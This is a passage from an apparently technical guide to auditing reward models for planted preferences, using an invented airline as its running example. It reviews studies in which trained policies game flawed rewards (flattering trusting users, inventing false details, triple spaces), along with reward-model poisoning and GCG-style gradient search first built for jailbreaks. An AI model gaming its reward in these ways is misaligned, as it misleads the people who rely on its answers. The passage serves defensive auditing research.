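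### How far a few hundred updates go

The rise and fall in real quality that Gao and colleagues found in 2022 occurred with both PPO and best-of-n. The researchers held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, varied the trained reward models from 3 million to 3 billion, and left the KL penalty at zero in most runs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and c that differ between the two methods, real quality followed

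$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to about 6 nats of KL divergence, held when tested with n as high as 60,000, or 10 nats.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and more to reach the point where quality declined. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the result of the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Because part of that divergence is unrelated to the reward, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. The reward model's score is a better but imperfect basis for comparison. Early in training, PPO showed a larger gap between that score and real quality than best-of-n did, but it later reached a higher peak of real quality.

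For planted content, the warning about KL matters more than the curves, because a run whose overall divergence looks modest can still have completely changed one narrow habit. If nothing else changes, raising the share of answers that include Norvane, the invented airline, from 0.01% to 1.5% adds only about 0.06 nats of KL divergence, while raising it from 0.01% to 69% adds about 5.7.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping early. A stronger penalty halted the policy sooner but didn't change the quality it had reached at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. If the same holds for a short run, there is a rough way to read one that stops at K nats. Treat it as the optimum for whatever β would have cost K nats. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, that gives

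$$\text{odds multiplier} \approx e^{(b/s)\sqrt{2K}}$$

At 5 nats, a bonus of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 24, and a bonus of two multiplies them by about 560. From a base rate of 0.01%, the name would reach 0.24% of answers with the smaller bonus and 5.3% with the larger. I would not rely on the second digit of either percentage. Wasted movement pushes the true figure down, but a network can easily learn to favor a single name across all prompts at once, which could push it up.

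*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also accounts for M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. It finds that the best achievable gain in quality grows with the square root of log M, and the optimal KL divergence grows with log M. The researchers treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. To approximate reinforcement learning, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and weighted them by the exponential formula above. Best-of-n gave nearly the same curves as this weighting. They did not train any policies, which they list as future work.

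If the law carries over, a candidate trained on a million comparisons should withstand about 4.6 nats more optimization than one trained on 10,000 before errors from having too little data take over. There is no reason to expect more data of the same mixture to delay the effect of a planted preference, because the data consistently support it.

The weighting method needs no training, so an auditor who has stored the answers from a best-of-n audit can apply it in minutes. It gives no weight at any β to a name that doesn't occur in the stored answers, so it has the same limit as best-of-n, and only a policy that writes new answers can get past that limit.

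### The policy has to write the content first

A run of 200 updates with 256 answers each samples 51,200 answers. If the policy mentions Norvane in 0.01% of its answers, about five of these will contain the name before any reinforcement takes hold. At 0.0001%, the expected number is 0.05, so there is a 95% chance that the name never appears. In that case the candidate never scores an answer containing it, so the size of the bonus makes no difference. At b/β = 10, the optimum in the table above would put the name in 2.2% of answers, but a run that never samples the name cannot move toward that optimum.

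Even five mentions of the name may not be enough to teach the model to favor it. The first appears after about 40 updates on average. With a bonus of one standard deviation, about one mention in six still scores below the average ordinary answer, and the algorithm discourages those. When a mention scores well, the algorithm raises the probability of every word in the answer, not just the name. An auditor who ran best-of-n on the same 51,200 answers would find the same five mentions, so reinforcement learning does better only if some of them lead the model to mention the name more often.

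Once a word starts to become more common in answers to some prompts, the increase can quickly spread to others, because one network answers all the prompts. In the clearest case, OpenAI applied the playful-personality reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Similarly, a name reinforced on questions about flights could become more common in answers about bread.

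Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long reward hacking takes to start. They used a language model as the judge, in place of a trained reward model, and had a second judge add a fixed bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a specific output format. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions (VerInstruct) and answer health questions (HealthBench). They dated the onset of reward hacking to the update at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

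| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (update) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | None | – |
| HealthBench | Output format | None | – |

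A 200-update audit would have reached the onset in three of these eight runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of an onset in two runs to the feature being rare on those tasks, and suggest that much longer training might have produced one.

The odds ratio in the last column compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 updates. Features with a ratio below 1 were more common in unsuccessful answers, and they took longest to spread because ordinary improvement worked against them. The pattern was the same with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, although features spread faster with larger bonuses. This is a problem for the audit because mentioning an airline in an answer about bread probably makes the answer worse, so a planted name is more likely to behave like self-praise than like the features that spread within 120 updates.

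An auditor should therefore try to raise the base rate before adding more updates. The methods that help best-of-n also help here, including starting from a throwaway policy fine-tuned on the candidate's preferred answers. A training prompt can also ask the policy to mention a company or public figure, which makes names of that type much more common.

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the onset of hacking from the training logs alone. A language-model agent that compared early checkpoints with late ones detected it in all six runs where hacking occurred, with an average error of 20 updates. Monitors that looked at one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six. Blessings and self-praise can look innocent in a single answer, and the change is visible only in comparison with the policy's earlier answers.

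### A strong preference that barely reached the policy

Google researchers Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, give the most direct measurement of how much of a reward model's bias a policy picks up in a modest run. They wanted to detect whether a company had trained on documents that users had uploaded in confidence. They put a marker in some documents and gave favourable feedback to answers that responded to it with an odd string, such as a run of capital letters. A model trained on those documents should become slightly more likely to write the string when the marker appears.

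Their experiment simulated this pipeline with models of 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. The altered examples made up 1% of the data. For each of two datasets, they trained 100 policies with one pass of PPO or GRPO, half with access to the documents and half without. They measured the reward model's bias as the difference between its scores for the odd answer with and without the marker. They measured the effect on the policy as the matching difference in the log-probability of the string.

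| Dataset | Bias in the reward model (points) | Effect on the policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (question answering) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| QMSUM (meeting summaries) | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues divide the policies' shift in log-odds by the reward model's bias and conclude that 17% to 23% of the signal got through. That ratio mixes units, since the shift is in nats and the bias is in reward points. The exponential formula gives a better comparison, because it predicts that a bias b changes the log-odds by about b/β at the optimum. Their GRPO runs used β = 0.04, so a bias of 0.48 would add about 12 nats, and the policies moved by less than 1% of that. The comparison is loose, because GRPO rescales rewards and because the bias compares documents with and without the marker rather than answers with and without the string. Still, it suggests that runs of this size stop much closer to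 the starting policy than "17% to 23%" implies.

An increase of 0.08 nats makes the string about 8% more probable. If Norvane has a base rate of 0.01%, this would raise its expected number of mentions in 51,200 answers from 5.1 to 5.5, a difference too small to detect by counting words. So the candidate may still have a bias of half a point or more even when a short run shows nothing unusual.

The team could see the effect because they knew which string to look for. They gave the policy the start of an answer and measured the probability that the string came next, averaged over many held-out documents, rather than waiting for the policy to write it. Even so, at a 10% false positive rate, they detected the policies whose training involved the altered examples 67% of the time on RepliQA and 60% on QMSUM. Some policies showed a strong effect and others none under the same procedure. When the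 altered examples made up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, the effect almost disappeared.

An auditor can use the probability test only after identifying a suspicious output, perhaps through best-of-n sampling. Measuring the probability of the name "Norvane" at each checkpoint, for example, takes little compute and can reveal a trend long before the name appears in the samples.

The attenuation doesn't mean the bias will be as weak in the main run. Chen and colleagues rewarded the string on only 1% of examples and made one pass over the data, whereas Wang and colleagues offered their bonus on every answer. Once hacking began in Wang and colleagues' runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 updates in all but one run. A bias can be barely noticeable during the period an audit covers and then grow quickly.

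### Differences from the main run

The auditor chooses four of the differences, starting with the policy. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by nearly the same amount and peaked at almost the same KL, which gives some support for using a small model. But they tried only those two sizes, and they measured general quality. A small model may write a given name less often than a large one, or may be unable to produce what the candidate reward model rewards. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B directly to use the rewarded format, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features. On VerInstruct, the format also spread more slowly after onset than any other feature. A more capable policy could pick it up sooner.

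An audit can miss a preference entirely if its prompts don't elicit it. The playful personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. An audit with ordinary prompts and no personality instruction would have been unlikely to reveal the reward for mentioning goblins, however long it ran.

A short run moves the policy less than its share of the updates implies. If KL grows with the square of the number of updates, as it did for Gao and colleagues without a penalty, a run one tenth as long as the main one reaches about a hundredth of the KL. The audit's weaker penalty has the opposite effect, letting the policy move further from its start in the same number of updates. The auditor can correct for both by reporting how much the average score rose, in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores, and comparing that with the rise the developers expect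 from the main run. If the audit raised the score by one standard deviation and the developers expect the main run to raise it by four, a clean audit covers only the early part of the main run.

Even a run with the same settings as the main one shows only one of the outcomes that training could produce. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected the exploits from one training run, used that run's answers to train a new reward model, and ran the training again. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one. The second policy hacked it too, mostly by different exploits, and quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Some of the difference must come from the change of reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much two runs against the same candidate would disagree. Together with the uneven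 results of Chen and colleagues, though, it is a reason to prefer several short runs with different random seeds to one run of the same total length, at least when the base rate is high enough for each short run to meet the content. It also means that a candidate retrained after a failed audit needs a new audit.

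## Searching directly over tokens and instructions

Best-of-n sampling and short reinforcement-learning runs can test only the content that a policy happens to write. An auditor can avoid this limit by choosing the text to score. The simplest way is to score every token in the vocabulary. For longer text, an algorithm can raise a string's score by swapping its tokens, or a language model can keep rewriting the policy's instructions until the answers score higher.

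These searches can expose faults that the other methods miss, and vice versa. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimizing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and changing its prompt. Its small exact example shows that the location of a scoring defect changes which behaviour each method favours.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters the same question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models based on Google's Gemma language models and about 128,000 in those based on Meta's Llama 3, including whole words, word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code.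 The method doesn't need a policy to generate answers, so it also scores answers that a language model would rarely give.

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and the one based on Llama gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom". Their lowest-scoring tokens differed more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to programming terms. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the second reflects training for helpfulness.

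A statistical test for outliers would not pick a planted word out of such a list. The Gemma-based model's scores averaged −5.28 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which puts "LOVE", a sensible answer, seven standard deviations above average. An auditor has to look instead for high-ranking words that don't make sense. The oddest word near the top of that list was "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It ranked just above "Wonder", and nothing suggests that anyone planted it.

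Asking the opposite question helps to separate sensible answers from strange ones. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever as well as the best, many tokens scored badly on both questions, and others scored well on only one. A few scored well on both, including "sonder" and non-answers such as "depends" and "impossible". A planted word that the reward model prefers regardless of the prompt should also score well on both. Adding a token's two scores would therefore push words like "love" down the list and leave the planted word near the top.

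The scan also showed that most of the reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. All ten did so on "best thing ever" and seven did on "worst thing ever". This is partly because positive words are more common, but the bias remained in some models after the researchers controlled for sentiment. A rare word near the top is therefore a little more surprising than a common one.

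The other bias concerns words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model above, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of about 128,000 tokens. Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers think the reward models learned to give the words themselves low scores because preference data mentions such groups disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers.

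If an attacker planted a penalty for a rival airline's name, an audit that reads only the highest-scoring results would miss it. Those results wouldn't mention the rival, but neither would most ordinary answers, so nothing would look wrong. In a full scan of the tokens, the name would appear among the lowest scores, provided that it is a single token.

The ten reward models disagreed enough that scanning one is little help in predicting the results for another. On the EloEverything items, the average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so they agreed on the order of a random pair of items about 78% of the time. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, but "Sports bra" for one and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. An unusual winner is weak evidence of tampering because ordinary reward models also produce winners like these.

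### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of the disagreement comes from the language models that developers build reward models on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested the ten reward models using 54 variations of the original questions and two word lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, or individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and the other covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "family". When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based one.

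The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even before instruction tuning. To check the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same comparisons with the same settings, and scanned the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A Gemma-based and a Llama-based model from another developer also remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer's training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

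So a word may rank near the top of a scan even if neither an attacker nor the comparisons put it there. Scans of saved checkpoints can help tell these cases apart. An inherited preference is present from the start, while a planted one has to be learned from the comparisons, so its score should rise during training. Ordinary comparisons can also raise a word's score, so a rise is only a reason for suspicion. In one of the researchers' runs, for example, the Gemma-based model gradually raised the scores of agency words such as "choice" and lowered those of communion words such as "neighbors".

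### Why the full scan stops at one token

None of these scans would find Norvane, the invented airline. Language models have single tokens for common words but split unfamiliar names into pieces, so the name would take at least two tokens. Scanning quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. The table is based on an assumed vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and hardware that computes 1,000 scores a second.

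| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 256,000 | 4 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 66 billion | 2 years |
| 3 tokens | 17 quadrillion | 530,000 years |

A hundred times more hardware would bring pairs down to about a week per prompt and leave triples out of reach.

An auditor can instead score each item on a list. The EloEverything comparison did this on a small scale, with items averaging 2.1 words each. Scoring 100,000 companies, politicians, products and organizations in 100 different contexts each would produce 10 million scores and take a little under three hours at the same speed. Names can be any number of tokens long. However, this method can find Norvane only if somebody puts it on the list, and an attacker can choose a name too obscure for most lists.

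The context around a word also matters, because developers train reward models mostly on full answers. Christian and colleagues caution that their one-word test isolates reward models from the way developers use them. A word that scores well alone may not raise the score of a paragraph. A more realistic test leaves a gap in an ordinary answer (for example, "I first read about this on the website of ___") and scores the answer with each name in the gap. This text is much closer to what a policy writes, and scoring it takes the same compute for short answers.

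Scanning a list of words or phrases cannot find every kind of preference. For example, it would miss a planted preference for answers with exactly four bullet points. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding superficial text features that predict labels, and applies it to the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench 2. Most of the features it found were structural, such as length thresholds, the number of list items and the amount of formatting.

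### Following the gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for longer strings without trying every one. Researchers devised it in 2023 to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) places GCG in a line of methods that includes HotFlip, a 2018 algorithm that replaces one token at a time. Christian and colleagues adapted GCG in their 2025 paper to look for answers with very high or very low reward.

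The method works because a reward model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. The score changes smoothly as those numbers change, so calculus gives an estimate of what would happen if a different token took a given place. If e_v is the embedding of token v, and y_i is the token now in position i, replacing y_i with v changes the score by roughly

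$$r(x, y_{i \to v}) - r(x, y) \approx (e_v - e_{y_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{y_i}} r(x, y)$$

One gradient computation supplies this estimate for every position and every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is crude, because swapping a token is a jump rather than a small change, so the algorithm uses it only to make a shortlist:

1. Start with a string of fixed length, such as twenty copies of the letter x.
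2. Compute the gradient, and shortlist the replacements with the highest estimated gain at each position (typically 256).
3. Make a batch of new strings, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Score the whole batch, keep the best string and return to step two.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024) applied the algorithm to chatbots, using 20 tokens, batches of 256 and 1,000 rounds. On a reward model, the same settings would need 256,000 scores and 1,000 gradient computations. A full scan of Gemma's vocabulary on one prompt needs about as many scores, but the algorithm searches a space of some 10¹⁰⁸ possible strings. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) used batches of 512, which would double the number of scores.

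Searching a reward model this way is easier than attacking a chatbot. A chatbot writes its answer as a series of separate word choices, and gradients can't pass through them. An attacker therefore has to pick some target text in advance, adjust the prompt to make it more probable, and hope that the rest of the answer follows. A reward model's output is one number that depends directly on the tokens in the answer, so the auditor can optimize that number without guessing which answers the candidate scores highly. But the auditor needs the candidate's weights, which developers have for their own models but not for models they use through another company's service. The same algorithm can search over the prompt for a trigger, as entrants did in a 2024 competition discussed later.

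Christian and colleagues ran their search on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. In the shortest searches, the original algorithm tended to get stuck in loops, so they added fixes from later work. The best three-token answer they found for the greatest thing ever was "LIFE." preceded by the asterisks that mark bold text. It scored 9.4, about twice as much as "LOVE" in the one-token scan. Longer searches produced strings like these:

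| Question | Starting string | Part of the string found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | Row of x's | "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" | 9.7 |
| Best thing ever | Sensible sentence | "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" | 9.3 |
| Worst thing ever | Row of x's | "This famous response WINS!" | 7.5 |

The two searches on the same question found different strings because the algorithm improves its starting string one swap at a time and can stop when no single swap raises the score. Repeating the search from different starting points is therefore worth the extra compute, and content that appears in several results is stronger evidence of what the reward model favors. Here the strings all contain warm greetings to the reader, and the third also contains self-praise. High-scoring short answers often contained emoji.

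This was a small demonstration on one reward model and a few questions, and nobody had planted anything for the search to find. The search would probably struggle to find a planted name because it changes one token at a time. If Norvane takes two tokens and only the full name earns the bonus, adding either token raises the score only when the other is already there.

### Fluency penalties

Most of the high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, and a policy may never write anything like them, because the solution to the penalized training objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting policy gives each token of an 18-token garbled string a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the whole string has a log-probability of −166. An ordinary answer of the same length might have a log-probability of about −18. At β = 0.1, the garbled string would have to score almost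 15 points higher to become as probable as the ordinary one. The best garbled string in the table scored 9.7, so it would become as probable as the ordinary answer only if that answer scored below −5.

Such a string proves that the reward model has a fault, but training would probably not exploit it. At β = 0.01 the required lead falls to 1.5 points, so the finding matters more to a developer who plans to train with almost no penalty. Garbled strings can also take all the top places in an audit and hide a fluent answer with a smaller bonus that the policy would readily learn.

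The usual remedy is to reward the search for fluency as well as score. With π₀ as the starting policy, the search maximizes

$$r(x, y) + \lambda \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where λ sets the price of improbable text. Setting λ equal to the β of the main run gives this objective a precise meaning. The logarithm of the optimal policy's probability for an answer is r/β + log π₀ minus a constant, so the answer that maximizes the penalized objective is the single most probable answer of the policy that full training would approach.

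The penalty also counts against planted content, which is usually improbable too. Suppose the most likely token at some point in an answer has a probability of 50%, and the name could replace it without changing the probability of the rest of the answer. The table gives the smallest bonus, in points, that would keep the name in the winning answer.

| Probability of the name at that point | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
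|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.6 |

An auditor who sets λ at 0.5 to get readable winners would miss a two-point preference for a name that the main run, at β = 0.05, would amplify enormously. So λ should be no higher than the β planned for the main run. Even then, the penalty makes the search harder, because changing one word of a fluent sentence usually breaks it, and the algorithm tends to avoid swaps that make the sentence worse, even if a later swap would repair it.

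The auditor can also search without a penalty and look for recurring elements in the garbled text that scores highest, such as a name, an emoji or a line of self-praise. The auditor can then insert each element into ordinary answers to see whether it still raises the score. This approach doesn't exclude improbable content, but it requires testing more pairs.

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues ran into the problem of improbable text from another direction. The formula for the optimal policy also works backwards. Given a policy before and after training, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities shows, up to a constant and a scale, what reward the training must have supplied. An auditor could apply this to the policy from a short reinforcement-learning run. A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so a scan of all one-token answers takes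 one pass per policy instead of hundreds of thousands of scores. But the raw ratio puts junk at the top, because a token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion looks as if training had favoured it strongly. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p before and q after:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

To test the measure, they planted a preference in a copy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by training it to answer questions about the best thing ever with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, the weighted measure and three of the seven other measures they tried each put all ten words in their top ten. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy, since the altered model answered every test question with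 one of the planted words.

The weighting hides subtler preferences for the same reason a fluency penalty does. A word that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 0.0035, while an ordinary word that rises from 20% to 22% scores 0.020. To find a planted word early, the auditor also needs to look at the unweighted ratios, perhaps after excluding tokens that are still extremely improbable in both policies.

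### Rewriting the instructions

Searching over instructions avoids garbled text because the policy writes every answer. The instructions can still make it write things that it would almost never write unprompted. The prompt whose answers score highest may also describe in plain words which answers the reward model scores highly.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) with GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer. The policy answers a set of examples under a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and the reward function scores the answers. A second language model reads the examples, answers and scores, then proposes a better system prompt. The loop repeats and keeps the prompts that earn the most reward. The policy's weights never change, so whatever the search has found is in the text of the prompt.

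The researchers built three settings with deliberate flaws in the reward. The first gave multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded following the hint. The second simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas, and rewarded agreement only when a user's history showed uncritical trust in AI advice. The third asked for chains of linked words with a self-critique, and admitting a weakness could lead a language-model grader to mark the chain down. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. In the second setting, the winning prompt told the policy to check the user's history for signs of trust, then confirm the suspicions of trusting users and debunk those of sceptical ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit the rewards at similar rates mentioned the exploits less consistently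 in their written reasoning.

These were hand-built rewards with large flaws, and a reward model trained on comparisons may be harder to describe in a prompt. The search was also a weaker optimizer than reinforcement learning, and in two of the three settings no prompt earned as much reward as the trained policy. Showing the optimizer answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, and an auditor who has done a short training run can do the same.

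Prompt optimization can also miss a behaviour that the reward favours if the policy already does it, because the winning prompt then doesn't need to mention it. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the policy often skipped the self-critique without being told to, so the researchers had to reword the task before the exploit could show up in the optimized prompts. The same problem could easily hide a preference for, say, bold text. It matters less for a planted name like Norvane, which an ordinary policy seldom mentions.

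The larger difficulty with a name is that the optimizer needs a clue to find it, and the scored answers it receives will seldom contain one. It can still approach the name in stages. An instruction to recommend companies might raise the score a little, and one to recommend airlines might raise it further. This depends on the preference spreading to similar names, as it did in *Best-of-Venom*.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show how a search in stages can find unexpected biases. They search over short descriptions of features instead of system prompts. One language model reads answers and their scores and suggests features that the reward model may favour. Another edits answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both versions. They keep the features with the most promising results,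 use a language model to generate variations on them and repeat the process.

They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2. For questions about the assistant's political opinions, one answer in the original sample contained a typo, which prompted the hypothesis that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes. Answers edited to include them scored 0.40 lower on average. A variation, repeating words, did worse. Adding extra spaces between words then raised the score by 0.91, and the search ended with triple spaces. That preference held up on new prompts with three different models doing the editing. Best-of-n sampling would have had little chance of finding it, because an ordinary policy would hardly ever triple its spaces.

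The search also found that the same reward model favoured invented quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. Following this lead, the researchers wrote a broader description by hand, covering any specific but false detail about such events. These details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, but a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the false details only 16% of the time.

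Two parts of this method need changing for an audit of planted preferences. First, each search covers one topic, because a reward model's preferences can vary by topic. Skywork-V2-8B gave lists an average of 2.3 extra points in answers to how-to questions and almost nothing across a broad mix of prompts. Somebody has to choose the topics, and searches about politics or programming will not find a preference that applies only to travel questions. Second, the method discards any feature that the judge model rates favorably, since it aims to find preferences that people would reject. The judge would probably give a low rating to a mention of Norvane in an answer about bread, so the search would keep it. But the judge might well give a high rating to a recommendation to fly Norvane in an answer about cheap flights, and the search would then drop the preference that an attacker would most want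 to plant. An auditor should rank features by the reward model's scores alone and have a person judge which ones are suspicious.

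## Comparing against a second reward model

An audit ranks answers by the candidate's score, which ordinary biases can raise as well as a planted preference. Almost every reward model has such biases, and answers that benefit from them can rank above one that mentions Norvane, the invented airline. An auditor can filter out many of these answers by scoring the same set with a reference reward model trained on other data. The suspicious answers are those that the candidate scores much higher than the reference does.

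### Common biases in the top-scoring answers

Reward models tend to give high scores to well-formatted, confident or flattering answers, and many also favor long ones. In one test for *BiasReducer*, five reward models compared answers from a public collection of chatbot comparisons, in cases where style conflicted with what people had preferred. The models matched the human choice 32.8% of the time on average, and the worst matched it 20.3% of the time, while picking at random would have matched it half the time.

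These biases showed up under optimization when the same researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against one of the five reward models. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331 on average. A separate judge model rated the new answers more sycophantic and more needlessly wordy, but hardly better overall (4.29 out of 10, up from 4.24). An auditor reading the highest-scoring answers from such a run would mostly find padding.

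Flattery is harder to filter out than length, because no simple count measures it. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of their five reward models could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

### The gap objective

Let R₁ be the candidate's score and R₂ the reference's. Instead of looking for the highest R₁, the auditor looks for the answer that solves

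$$\max_y \; R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

The weight λ sets how much the reference's score counts. A bias that both models share raises both terms and largely cancels, while content that only the candidate rewards raises just the first term. The minimum score T(x) for prompt x excludes answers that the candidate scores poorly, since training would not push a policy toward them.

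Scores from two reward models have different scales, so the auditor first rescales each model's scores on ordinary answers to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The objective then works with any of the search methods:

- In best-of-n sampling, the auditor scores the stored answers with both models, drops those below the threshold and keeps the answer with the largest gap for each prompt. No new text is necessary. Baumgärtner and colleagues' comparison of poisoned and clean reward models on the same answers was a simple version of this.
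- In a short reinforcement-learning run, the gap replaces the score as the reward, and answers below the threshold receive a penalty.
- In a token search, the algorithm ranks replacement strings by the gap. If the two models split text into different tokens, their gradients don't line up. The auditor can then use the candidate's gradient to make the shortlist and both models to score it.

### The Adv-RM experiments

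The objective comes from Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) to find bad answers that a reward model overrates and use them to train a better one. They first considered maximizing the disagreement between models, but that search can return answers that every model scores highly and some score even higher. Giving the reference model, R₂, a weight greater than 1 pushes the search toward answers that R₂ scores very low.

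They trained a policy on the gap with reinforcement learning, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The threshold for each prompt was the candidate's average score for the starting policy's answers. They tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. A filter then kept the answers written during training that beat the threshold and had a gap more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for the starting policy's answers.

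In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its preferences, one as the candidate and the other as the reference, using the same comparisons in different random orders. A search succeeded on a prompt if it found two answers that the candidate and the large model ranked in opposite orders. A stricter criterion required an answer that the candidate scored above average and the large model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

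| Success rate over 128 prompts | Plain overoptimization | Gap objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Training prompts, strict criterion | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Test prompts, strict criterion | 1.3% | 100% |

For plain overoptimization, the researchers trained a policy on the candidate's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The policy's answers were often good, with small quirks such as excessive formatting, which an auditor doesn't want cluttering the results. The gap search also had four attempts at each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the largest gap.

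Each part of the method mattered. Under the strict criterion on training prompts, success fell from 92.9% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with λ = 1, and to zero without the threshold. The last result makes sense because, with λ at about 10, the easiest way to widen the gap is to write something terrible. Both scores then fall, but the reference's drop counts about ten times as much.

Bukharin and colleagues then tried three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which answers, judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged answers to 128 prompts.

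| Candidate | Plain overoptimization, human judges | Gap objective, human judges | Gap objective, DeepSeek R1 | Gap objective, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The researchers suspect that these answers can fool language-model judges too, which may explain the 24%. Each candidate had different exploits. The first candidate gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Exploits found on one model rarely worked on another.

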